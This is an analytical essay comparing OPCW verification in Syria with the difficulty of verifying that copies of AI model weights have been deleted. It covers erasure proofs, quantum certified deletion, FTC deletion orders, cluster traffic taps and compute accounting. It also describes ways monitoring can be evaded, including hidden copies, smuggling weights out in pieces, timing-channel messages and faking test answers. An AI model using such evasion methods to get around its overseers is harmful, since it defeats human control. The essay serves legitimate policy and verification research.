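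In August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had kept hidden for nearly 13 years. It was the first such verification in Syria since 2014. The bombs were unfilled Category 3 weapons, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no chemical agent, and added 42 items but no tonnes to the world total of destroyed chemical weapons.

| Item | Syria's count in May 2026 | Destruction announced by late November 2026 |
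|---|---|---|
| Aerial bombs | 54 | 42 |
| Surface-to-surface munitions | 25 | Possibly one |
| Sarin materials and mixing equipment | No figure given | None |

Neither Syria nor the OPCW has publicly explained the status of the other 12 bombs. They may be awaiting analysis or held as evidence, or some may have turned out not to be chemical munitions.

The "possibly one" rests on an uncertain claim by Syria's minister for emergencies, Raed al-Saleh. He told the Conference on 23 November 2026 that Syria had destroyed a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). The new head of the OPCW, Sabrina Dallafior, addressed the same meeting the next day, but the agency's summary of her speech, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*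 (Ibrahim, 2026), mentions only the 42 bombs. The missile may be a separate and very recent case, or the minister may have used the word "missile" loosely.

Dallafior also reported that in early November, six months after the May discovery, a team had identified what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

More of the weapons may have to be destroyed where they are. In 2025, Arias told the Council that weapons would usually be taken to one protected site, but that some would be leaking or too decayed to move. In October 2025 the Council allowed faster destruction on the spot in exceptional cases, under conditions he had proposed. The Secretariat must be able to verify that the destruction is irreversible, people nearby must be safe and the environment protected, and inspectors must first collect any evidence of past attacks.

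The last condition can conflict with the others. A leaking shell is dangerous to keep, but its fuze, markings and the impurities in its fill may help to establish who made it and who used it, and destroying the shell would also destroy that evidence. The Secretariat did not face this conflict at the American and Russian plants, where nobody was investigating recent attacks involving the weapons being destroyed.

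### Rights restored before the questions were answered

The 2021 suspension of Syria's rights was supposed to end only when the Director-General reported that Syria had met all three demands the Executive Council made in 2020. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them, but the Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026.

The Council could reinstate Syria's rights in July because the Conference had changed the test for doing so. In November 2025, the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which left the decision to the Council and required it to take "any progress made" into account. Qatar drafted the July decision and 66 states co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), published by Qatar's Ministry of Foreign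 Affairs. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that the Council adopted it by consensus. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that the OPCW gave a "change in circumstances" as the reason.

There is a good case for the decision, because the suspension was a penalty for the conduct of a government that no longer existed, and keeping it would have punished the people who were opening the archives. But the Council's vote settled only Syria's standing in the organisation and did not resolve the 19 issues. Reading the July decision as a finding that Syria's declaration was now sound would repeat the mistake some people made in 2014, when they took the destruction of the declared stock to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

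### What limits the search

Many of the suspected sites are dangerous to reach. Mines and unexploded munitions surround some of them, and in November 2026 Syria was asking several European governments for help with clearing them. The Secretariat has listed where Syria falls short of what it must provide, including protective equipment, trained staff and basic means of storing and transporting chemicals. Seven countries support the work through a group that Syria leads. At the 2025 pace of some 23 sites in about ten months, visiting another 80 or so would take nearly three years, not counting repeat visits, interruptions or the time to destroy anything found.

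Israeli air strikes have interrupted the work and may have destroyed some of what inspectors are looking for. After Assad fell, Israel bombed sites connected to the chemical weapons programme. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said that Israel attacked the remaining chemical capabilities and other strategic weapons so that they would not "fall into the hands of radicals" (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). That was a real danger in December 2024, when nobody was securely guarding the sites. But the UK government complained in *This is a window of opportunity* (2025) that Israeli military action had delayed OPCW deployments, and warned of the need to preserve evidence at the sites.

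Bombing can destroy a store of munitions without leaving a record of how many there were, so inspectors who arrive later face much the same task as UNSCOM did after Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991. A government can also use a strike as an excuse for missing items. Before Assad's fall, Syria moved two cylinders connected with the 2018 Douma attack without authorisation, then claimed that an attack on a weapons facility had destroyed them. The OPCW asked for details and had received no answer as of December 2023.

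Money may become the main limit on the OPCW's work in Syria. In early October 2026, Dallafior told diplomats in The Hague that member states, especially the United States, were paying their dues late and that the OPCW was running out of cash. She warned that it might have to cut core activities, "including in relation to Syria deployments", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Possessor states reimbursed the OPCW for inspecting declared weapons, but a search for undeclared ones in a country recovering from 14 years of war depends on contributions. Britain had given more than $3.8 million since December 2024, and the United States had urged other governments to contribute.

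Mohamad Katoub, who represents Syria at the OPCW, told an interviewer in May 2026 that he did not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". He partly blamed the Israeli strikes and the regional war. His doubt is credible because his government has to produce the declaration and would gain from promising more. The long search in Iraq also supports his doubt.

Syria nevertheless wants the case closed. In November its delegation asked the OPCW for a joint roadmap and timetable for finishing the inspections and destruction, so that the Council could lift the exceptional measures still applied to Syria, according to Arab News. China had argued in June for closing the case soon so that Syria could spend its resources on reconstruction. If Katoub is right, inspectors will not be able to resolve all 19 issues, and the governments on the Council will have to decide which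 they can leave unresolved.

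## Why deletion of copied model weights cannot be verified

Inspectors found some of Syria's hidden bombs nearly 13 years after the government had left them off its declaration. They had help from a new government, and steel bombs take up space and last for decades. A state that promised to delete a dangerous AI model could keep a copy of its weights on a drive that fits in a pocket. Other states could watch it destroy every copy it declared without learning whether it had kept another.

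Destroying a single copy is easy to verify. If the weights are on a drive in a data centre, an inspector can compute the file's hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the whole file and that changes if any number in the file changes. If the hash matches one taken while the model was in service, the drive holds the right file. The inspector then watches a machine shred the drive. This is simpler than neutralising sarin and leaves no liquid to treat. Inspectors could do the same for every copy on a declared list.

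Inspectors could not establish by these means that the list of copies was complete. Another copy found later by an inspector or handed over by a former employee would prove that the deletion was incomplete, but finding no copy would not prove that it was complete.

### Why an honest holder and a cheat look the same

Suppose two laboratories each have one drive holding the same model. The night before an inspection, one of them copies the file to a second drive and stores that drive in another city. Copying does not change the original. The next day, both laboratories do whatever the inspector asks, the hashes and serial numbers match, and both original drives go into the shredder. The inspector sees the same events at both laboratories, so cannot tell which one kept a copy.

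Let T stand for everything the inspector records during the procedure. For every possible record,

P(T | hidden copy) = P(T | no other copy)

Any rule that accepts or rejects a deletion based on T will therefore accept cheats exactly as often as honest holders. A rule that passes 99 per cent of honest laboratories will also pass 99 per cent of cheats, and the inspector could catch every cheat only by rejecting everyone. A more elaborate procedure does not help, because a cheat can carry it out just as faithfully.

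The effect on an inspector's suspicions is easy to calculate. Take the earlier example of 10,000 declared shells, where a state that has removed 100 of them passes a check of 300 random shells only 4.7 per cent of the time. An inspector who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the 100 shells are missing should lower it to about 4.5 per cent after a clean result:

0.5 × 0.047 / (0.5 × 0.047 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.045

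For the two laboratories, the 0.047 becomes 1, and the answer stays at 50 per cent.

Cryptographers accept this reasoning for ordinary data. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted message to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key can no longer read what is inside, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy and can read it if they later get the key. Goyal and Raizes (2025) observe in *Proofs of No Intrusion* that a client also cannot tell from ordinary data whether a hacker has stolen it, because "a perfect copy leaves no evidence".

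Encrypting the weights and then deleting the key does not avoid the problem, because the key is even easier to copy than the model. A typical key is 256 bits long and fits on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters.

The argument assumes that the weights are ordinary digital data, that the holder has storage the inspector cannot see, and that the holder had time to make a copy before the inspector took control. It also covers only what the inspector learns from the deletion itself. If an informant reports seeing the second drive leave the building, the inspector can tell the two laboratories apart. Researchers have found ways to weaken each assumption, but only under conditions that existing models rarely meet.

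### Proving that one device is empty

If a device's memory is completely full of something else, it has no room for a hidden file. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik used this fact to design a proof of secure erasure, which a distant verifier can run without opening the device. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, describe how it works:

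1. The verifier sends the device fresh random data, as much as its whole memory can hold.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites whatever was there.
3. The device computes a short code from all the data, using the last bits it received as the key, and sends back the code.
4. The verifier, who has the same data, computes the code and compares.

The key comes last so that the device cannot process the data as it arrives and throw it away. It has to keep everything until the end, and random data cannot be compressed. If a device with 100 kilobytes of memory kept a 20-kilobyte file, it would have no room for 20 kilobytes of the random data and would have to guess those 160,000 bits to get the code right.

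These protocols are meant to clear malicious software from cheap connected devices such as sensors. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven of them on three small processors, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills a terabyte, more than two million times as much. Size alone does not rule out Perito and Tsudik's method, since a link carrying ten gigabits a second would deliver a terabyte of random data in about 13 minutes. Other versions scale badly. One from 2011 sends only a short random value and makes the device fill its own memory by calculation, but the time this takes grows with the square of the memory, so a terabyte would take about five trillion times as long as 440 kilobytes.

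A device could also cheat by passing the random data to a nearby computer, which would work out the code for it. Early protocols assumed that this would not happen. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) mentions one scheme that enforced the assumption by jamming every other device nearby. Newer protocols, including those in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), time the device's answers instead. A signal needs at least a microsecond to reach a helper 150 metres away and return, so a late answer suggests outside help. These protocols have security proofs, but they guarantee the erasure of only most of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example in which 71 timed exchanges guarantee the erasure of 90 per cent of an eight-kilobyte memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes.

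An erasure proof cannot detect a copy made before the test. A laboratory that copied its weights to a second drive the night before can, without outside help, fill the declared drive with random data, return the right code, and still have the copy. Even for the declared drive, an erasure proof gives slightly less assurance than shredding. The verifier has to know how much memory the device really has, since a drive with a hidden second terabyte would pass. Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that these protocols do not try to defeat advanced forensic methods that recover overwritten data, because removing malicious software does not require it.

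Erasure proofs would be more useful in a sealed building where inspectors knew of every device, because the inspectors could then use them to show that no copy remained inside. They would still have to establish that no copy had left before they sealed the building.

### Data that nobody can copy

Certified deletion tries to prevent copying by storing information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A qubit can be a single particle of light. Under the laws of physics, no device can make perfect copies of unknown qubits. Measuring a qubit in one way can also destroy what a different measurement would have revealed.

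In rough outline, Broadbent and Islam's scheme lets Alice send Bob an encrypted message that he can later prove he has deleted. She writes random bits into a series of qubits, using one of two settings for each, which can be pictured as upright and diagonal. She scrambles the message using a value calculated from the upright bits, so nobody can read it without them. Bob does not know which setting she used for each qubit. To delete the message, he measures all the qubits in the diagonal setting and sends Alice the results. This gives the right values for the diagonal qubits and destroys the bits stored in the upright ones. Alice then checks his results for the diagonal qubits against the bits she wrote.

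Suppose there are 200 qubits, half in each setting. If Bob tries to save the message by measuring all of them in the upright setting, his answers for the 100 diagonal ones are guesses. He gets them all right with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰. If he measures only 20 in the upright setting, he still passes only about three times in 1,000, and he learns about ten of the 100 bits he needs. Alice's calculation mixes the bits so thoroughly that those ten are useless to him. Once Bob passes the check, he cannot read the message even if somebody later gives him the key.

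If Bob gets the key while he still has the qubits, he can read the message, copy it as ordinary data, and still produce a convincing certificate. This rules out the main use one would want for AI, which is verifying that a company running a model has deleted it. Such a company normally has the weights in readable form in the memory of its chips, so a certificate would show only that it had given up the encrypted version. The scheme fits a sealed backup better. A developer could deposit its encrypted weights with a foreign custodian who never received the key, and the custodian could later prove that it had given them up.

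Certified deletion of a terabyte would also take far more qubits than any existing device can hold. The original scheme needs a new secret key at least as long as the message each time, according to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026). Later schemes allowed public keys and made fewer idealised assumptions, but the number of qubits they needed per bit of the message grew with the desired level of security. At a typical security setting of 128, a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, would take on the order of 1,000 trillion qubits. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages. This is a large theoretical improvement, but Bob would still have to keep about eight trillion qubits intact until he deleted them.

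Alice could avoid using nearly all of the qubits by encrypting the model with an ordinary 256-bit key and protecting only that key with qubits. Bob would then keep an encrypted file that he could not open, and the guarantee would last as long as nobody broke the ordinary cipher.

The method of Chung and colleagues also works with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. In principle, Bob could use it to run a model he had never been able to read and then prove that he had deleted it. In Goyal and Raizes's scheme, a server with a quantum computer can repeatedly convince a client with an ordinary one that nobody has stolen usable data, without destroying the data. A treaty on model weights would need something close to this, because it would have to show that no usable copy had left the declared site. Both methods are still theoretical, and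 both require the data to be in quantum form from the start. Today's weights are ordinary files, and converting them now would not affect existing copies.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models since 2019, but they have no technical means of checking for copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, started with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data.

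Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled with the FTC in January 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition automatically for most of its users and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' pictures. It had 90 days to destroy the models, and it could have copied them in that time.

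In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos and demographic data to Clarifai, an AI company, to train face recognition models. On 7 April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, three million photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Nine days later the company told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with others. It did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Clarifai may well have told the truth, and the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. But the files had existed for up to 12 years, and the assurance that no copies remained came from the company itself.

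A certificate of this kind still has some value. Lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, and a company's employees may leave and talk. The company also cannot easily sell or license a model that it has certified as destroyed. These pressures discourage cheating, but they do not help an inspector tell an honest certificate from a false one. They would also have much less effect on a government, which controls its own courts and can use state secrecy to hide a model.

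The remedy has spread beyond the FTC. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that enforcers and litigants in several countries now invoke it, and that its use is no longer limited to models trained on illegally collected data. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, finds that litigants also ask for it in private lawsuits. Supporters value it as a way to deter companies and limit continuing harm, and it can partly do both even if a copy survives.

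The FTC may be losing interest in ordering such deletions. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, as saying that they "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The agency's settlement with OkCupid, released the day he spoke, required no deletion.

### Weapons and weights compared

| | Chemical weapons | Model weights |
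|---|---|---|
| Countability | Inspectors can count shells and weigh agent | Inspectors can count declared copies, but the total has no physical limit |
| Cost of copying | Each new tonne needs raw materials and a plant | Minutes or hours, and a cheap drive |
| Bulk | A tonne of sarin fills about 900 litres, without its shells | A trillion parameters at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a memory card weighing less than a gram |
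| Decay | Agent breaks down and munitions leak | The holder can renew the file perfectly before a drive fails |
| Traces | Breakdown products, metal fragments, impurities from manufacture | None in the original file; perhaps log entries on machines the holder controls |
| Cost of rebuilding | Plant, materials and time for every tonne | Thousands of chips for months if no copy survives, almost nothing if one does |

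Because of these differences, destroying part of a chemical stockpile reduces the danger, while deleting copies of a model makes no difference until the last one is gone. A state that destroys 99 per cent of its sarin would have to make more to replace it, so destruction could proceed in stages, measured by percentage. If a state deletes 99 of 100 copies of a model, it can restore them from the remaining copy in an afternoon.

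The last row shows why deletion is appealing. Training an advanced model from scratch is an industrial undertaking that costs billions of dollars, so a state that really deleted every copy would need a long and conspicuous effort to get the model back. A hidden copy would make that effort unnecessary, which gives a state that expects to want the model again a strong reason to keep one.

Verification in arms control has usually relied on the physical properties of weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. A drive emits nothing different after someone copies its contents. Fujimoto and Benz mainly discuss the difficulty of predicting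 what an AI system will do, but their point about physical measurement applies at least as strongly to counting copies.

### Guarded models and public ones

The chance of eliminating a model depends heavily on how many people have had it. Some companies keep their weights in a few guarded data centres and let customers use the model only over the internet. There may be thousands of working copies, because every group of chips that serves customers needs one, but the company can list the machines and the people with access to them. The number of people makes a large difference. If each of 100 people with access had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of having kept a copy, the chance that nobody did would be:

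0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

If the risk per person were one in a hundred, the chance would fall to 37 per cent. These figures are invented, and no inspection could confirm them. They also leave out theft, such as by a foreign intelligence service that may have taken the weights without the company knowing. In that case, even an honest list would be incomplete.

Inspectors could better judge whether anyone had copied a model if monitoring began before the model existed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable connecting an AI data centre to the outside world. The taps would record a hash of everything that passed. An auditor could later demand the original data for any piece of traffic, and the hash would not match if the operator substituted something harmless. A facility designed to protect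 the operator's secrets would then check the data for violations. A gateway would block subtler routes, such as messages hidden in the timing of signals. The paper estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Sampling traffic would favour the auditor because a thief who wants a working model has to move nearly all of it, whereas somebody diverting sarin can take as little as is useful. Suppose an operator smuggled out a terabyte of weights as 1,000 pieces of one gigabyte each, and the auditor checked a random 1 per cent of all traffic. The chance of the auditor missing every piece would be about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 23,000. This result depends on the auditor recognising a piece of the weights. Encrypted weights look like random numbers, so the operator would have to explain every sampled piece that looked random.

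Taps on cables cannot stop a person from carrying a drive out of the site, so the site would also need guards and searches like those at the gate of a destruction plant. Another proposal is to keep every copy encrypted so that only particular chips can open it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, suggests that such chips, or taps on the traffic between chips, might let inspectors confirm that a model stays contained. It adds that security features in chips pose unsolved technical problems, including whether a state can trust the supplier. Either arrangement would have to be in place before anyone could copy the weights, because neither could show whether they had already been copied.

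Anyone can download an open-weight model, often without leaving a name. The developer can take the file off its website, which stops new downloads from that site but does not affect copies on other people's computers. Even if a million people had downloaded a model and all but one in 10,000 deleted it on request, about 100 copies would still exist. Nobody could draw up a list of holders to check, because they are private individuals in many countries and a treaty would bind only their governments. No treaty can realistically aim to eliminate a model once its weights are public.

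### How much a hidden remainder matters

Nobody proved under the Chemical Weapons Convention that states had declared all their weapons, so it would be unfair to demand proof that every copy of an AI model's weights has been deleted. But leftover chemical weapons are harder to hide, keep and use than leftover copies of weights.

Hiding a useful stock of chemical weapons takes buildings, vehicles and people. After Iraq destroyed part of its stock without witnesses in 1991, inspectors still found enough buried metal and paper to reconstruct much of what had happened. One person can hide a terabyte of model weights where no excavation would find it. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to work less well when few accomplices are needed, and hiding a file may need only one.

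Chemical weapons are a burden to keep because shells corrode, the agent decomposes, and guards have to protect neighbours and soldiers from leaks. Syria's remaining munitions may have been a growing liability to whoever stored them. Model weights copied to several drives need almost no maintenance. They lose value as better models appear, but an agreement that froze the development of new models would preserve the value of existing ones.

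Using a nerve agent tends to expose the user, because victims fall ill in public and laboratories can identify the poison. In Khan Shaykhun, Syria, impurities tied the sarin to the government's declared stock. But the owner of a copied model can use it in private. If the owner sold access to it, outsiders might recognise its behaviour. However, Baker and colleagues point out that tests of public AI products would miss secret uses, and that a dishonest operator might spot the tests and fake the answers.

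However, copied weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and running them takes chips. Ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each could hold a terabyte of weights, and with a few more for working memory, they would fit in one or two large servers. Running the model for millions of users, or training a better one, takes far more chips, which gives inspectors something physical to look for.

### Checking large-scale computing instead

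Several proposals for AI treaties would verify how states use their chips rather than which weights they hold. Baker and colleagues set the threshold for large-scale computing at thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Under their framework, as in chemical verification, inspectors would check that declared uses were as described and followed the rules, and would look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. One rule the framework discusses would bar a state from further developing a dangerous model or deploying it on a large scale. A state could comply and still keep the weights, so inspectors would not need to verify deletion.

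A data centre could keep a record of what its chips had done so that the declared half could be checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator would report enough about a job that a data centre trusted by both sides could repeat it and see whether the results match. However, the checking system needs access to the operator's code, even if nobody on the other side reads it. According to the paper, a government might one day guard such information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

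Inspectors could then look for unreported work by comparing the records with physical measurements such as power use. This resembles the material balance for sarin. Suppose a data centre's power use suggests that all 10,000 of its chips were busy for a 30-day month, a total of 300,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs account for only 240,000, the operator has to explain the other 60,000, which is the work of 2,000 chips for a month.

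Measurement error limits this check, as it does the fluoride test. If the estimate is accurate to within 1 per cent, it cannot reveal 3,000 chip-days of unreported work. Running a copied model for a month on a server with a dozen chips would use only 360 chip-days. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that such sensors could detect small-scale use.

One verification proposal lists six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Because these overlap, the whole system need not fail if one of them does. But the technical methods would probably remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress, and many of them have not been built or tested. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though their results are uncertain.

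For undeclared data centres, the nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early inspection system, which concentrated on declared nuclear sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker knew of no major failure by its strongest version, although undetected cheating would not appear in that record. For AI, he recommends starting with a limited inspection system whose powers governments can quickly extend. This approach suits chips better than files, because ten thousand chips, at about a kilowatt each, draw about ten megawatts and need a large building and power connection.

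None of this covers a copied model that someone runs on a few machines. Baker and colleagues left small-scale computing largely out of their proposals, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers. They acknowledge that even a small deployment of a frontier model might be dangerous. A model that can help one person design a weapon is dangerous on a single server. Small-scale computing will also become harder to leave out, because consumer machines some years from now may have the computing power of an industrial installation today. Stolen weights become cheaper to run over time, unlike sarin shells, which become less reliable in storage.
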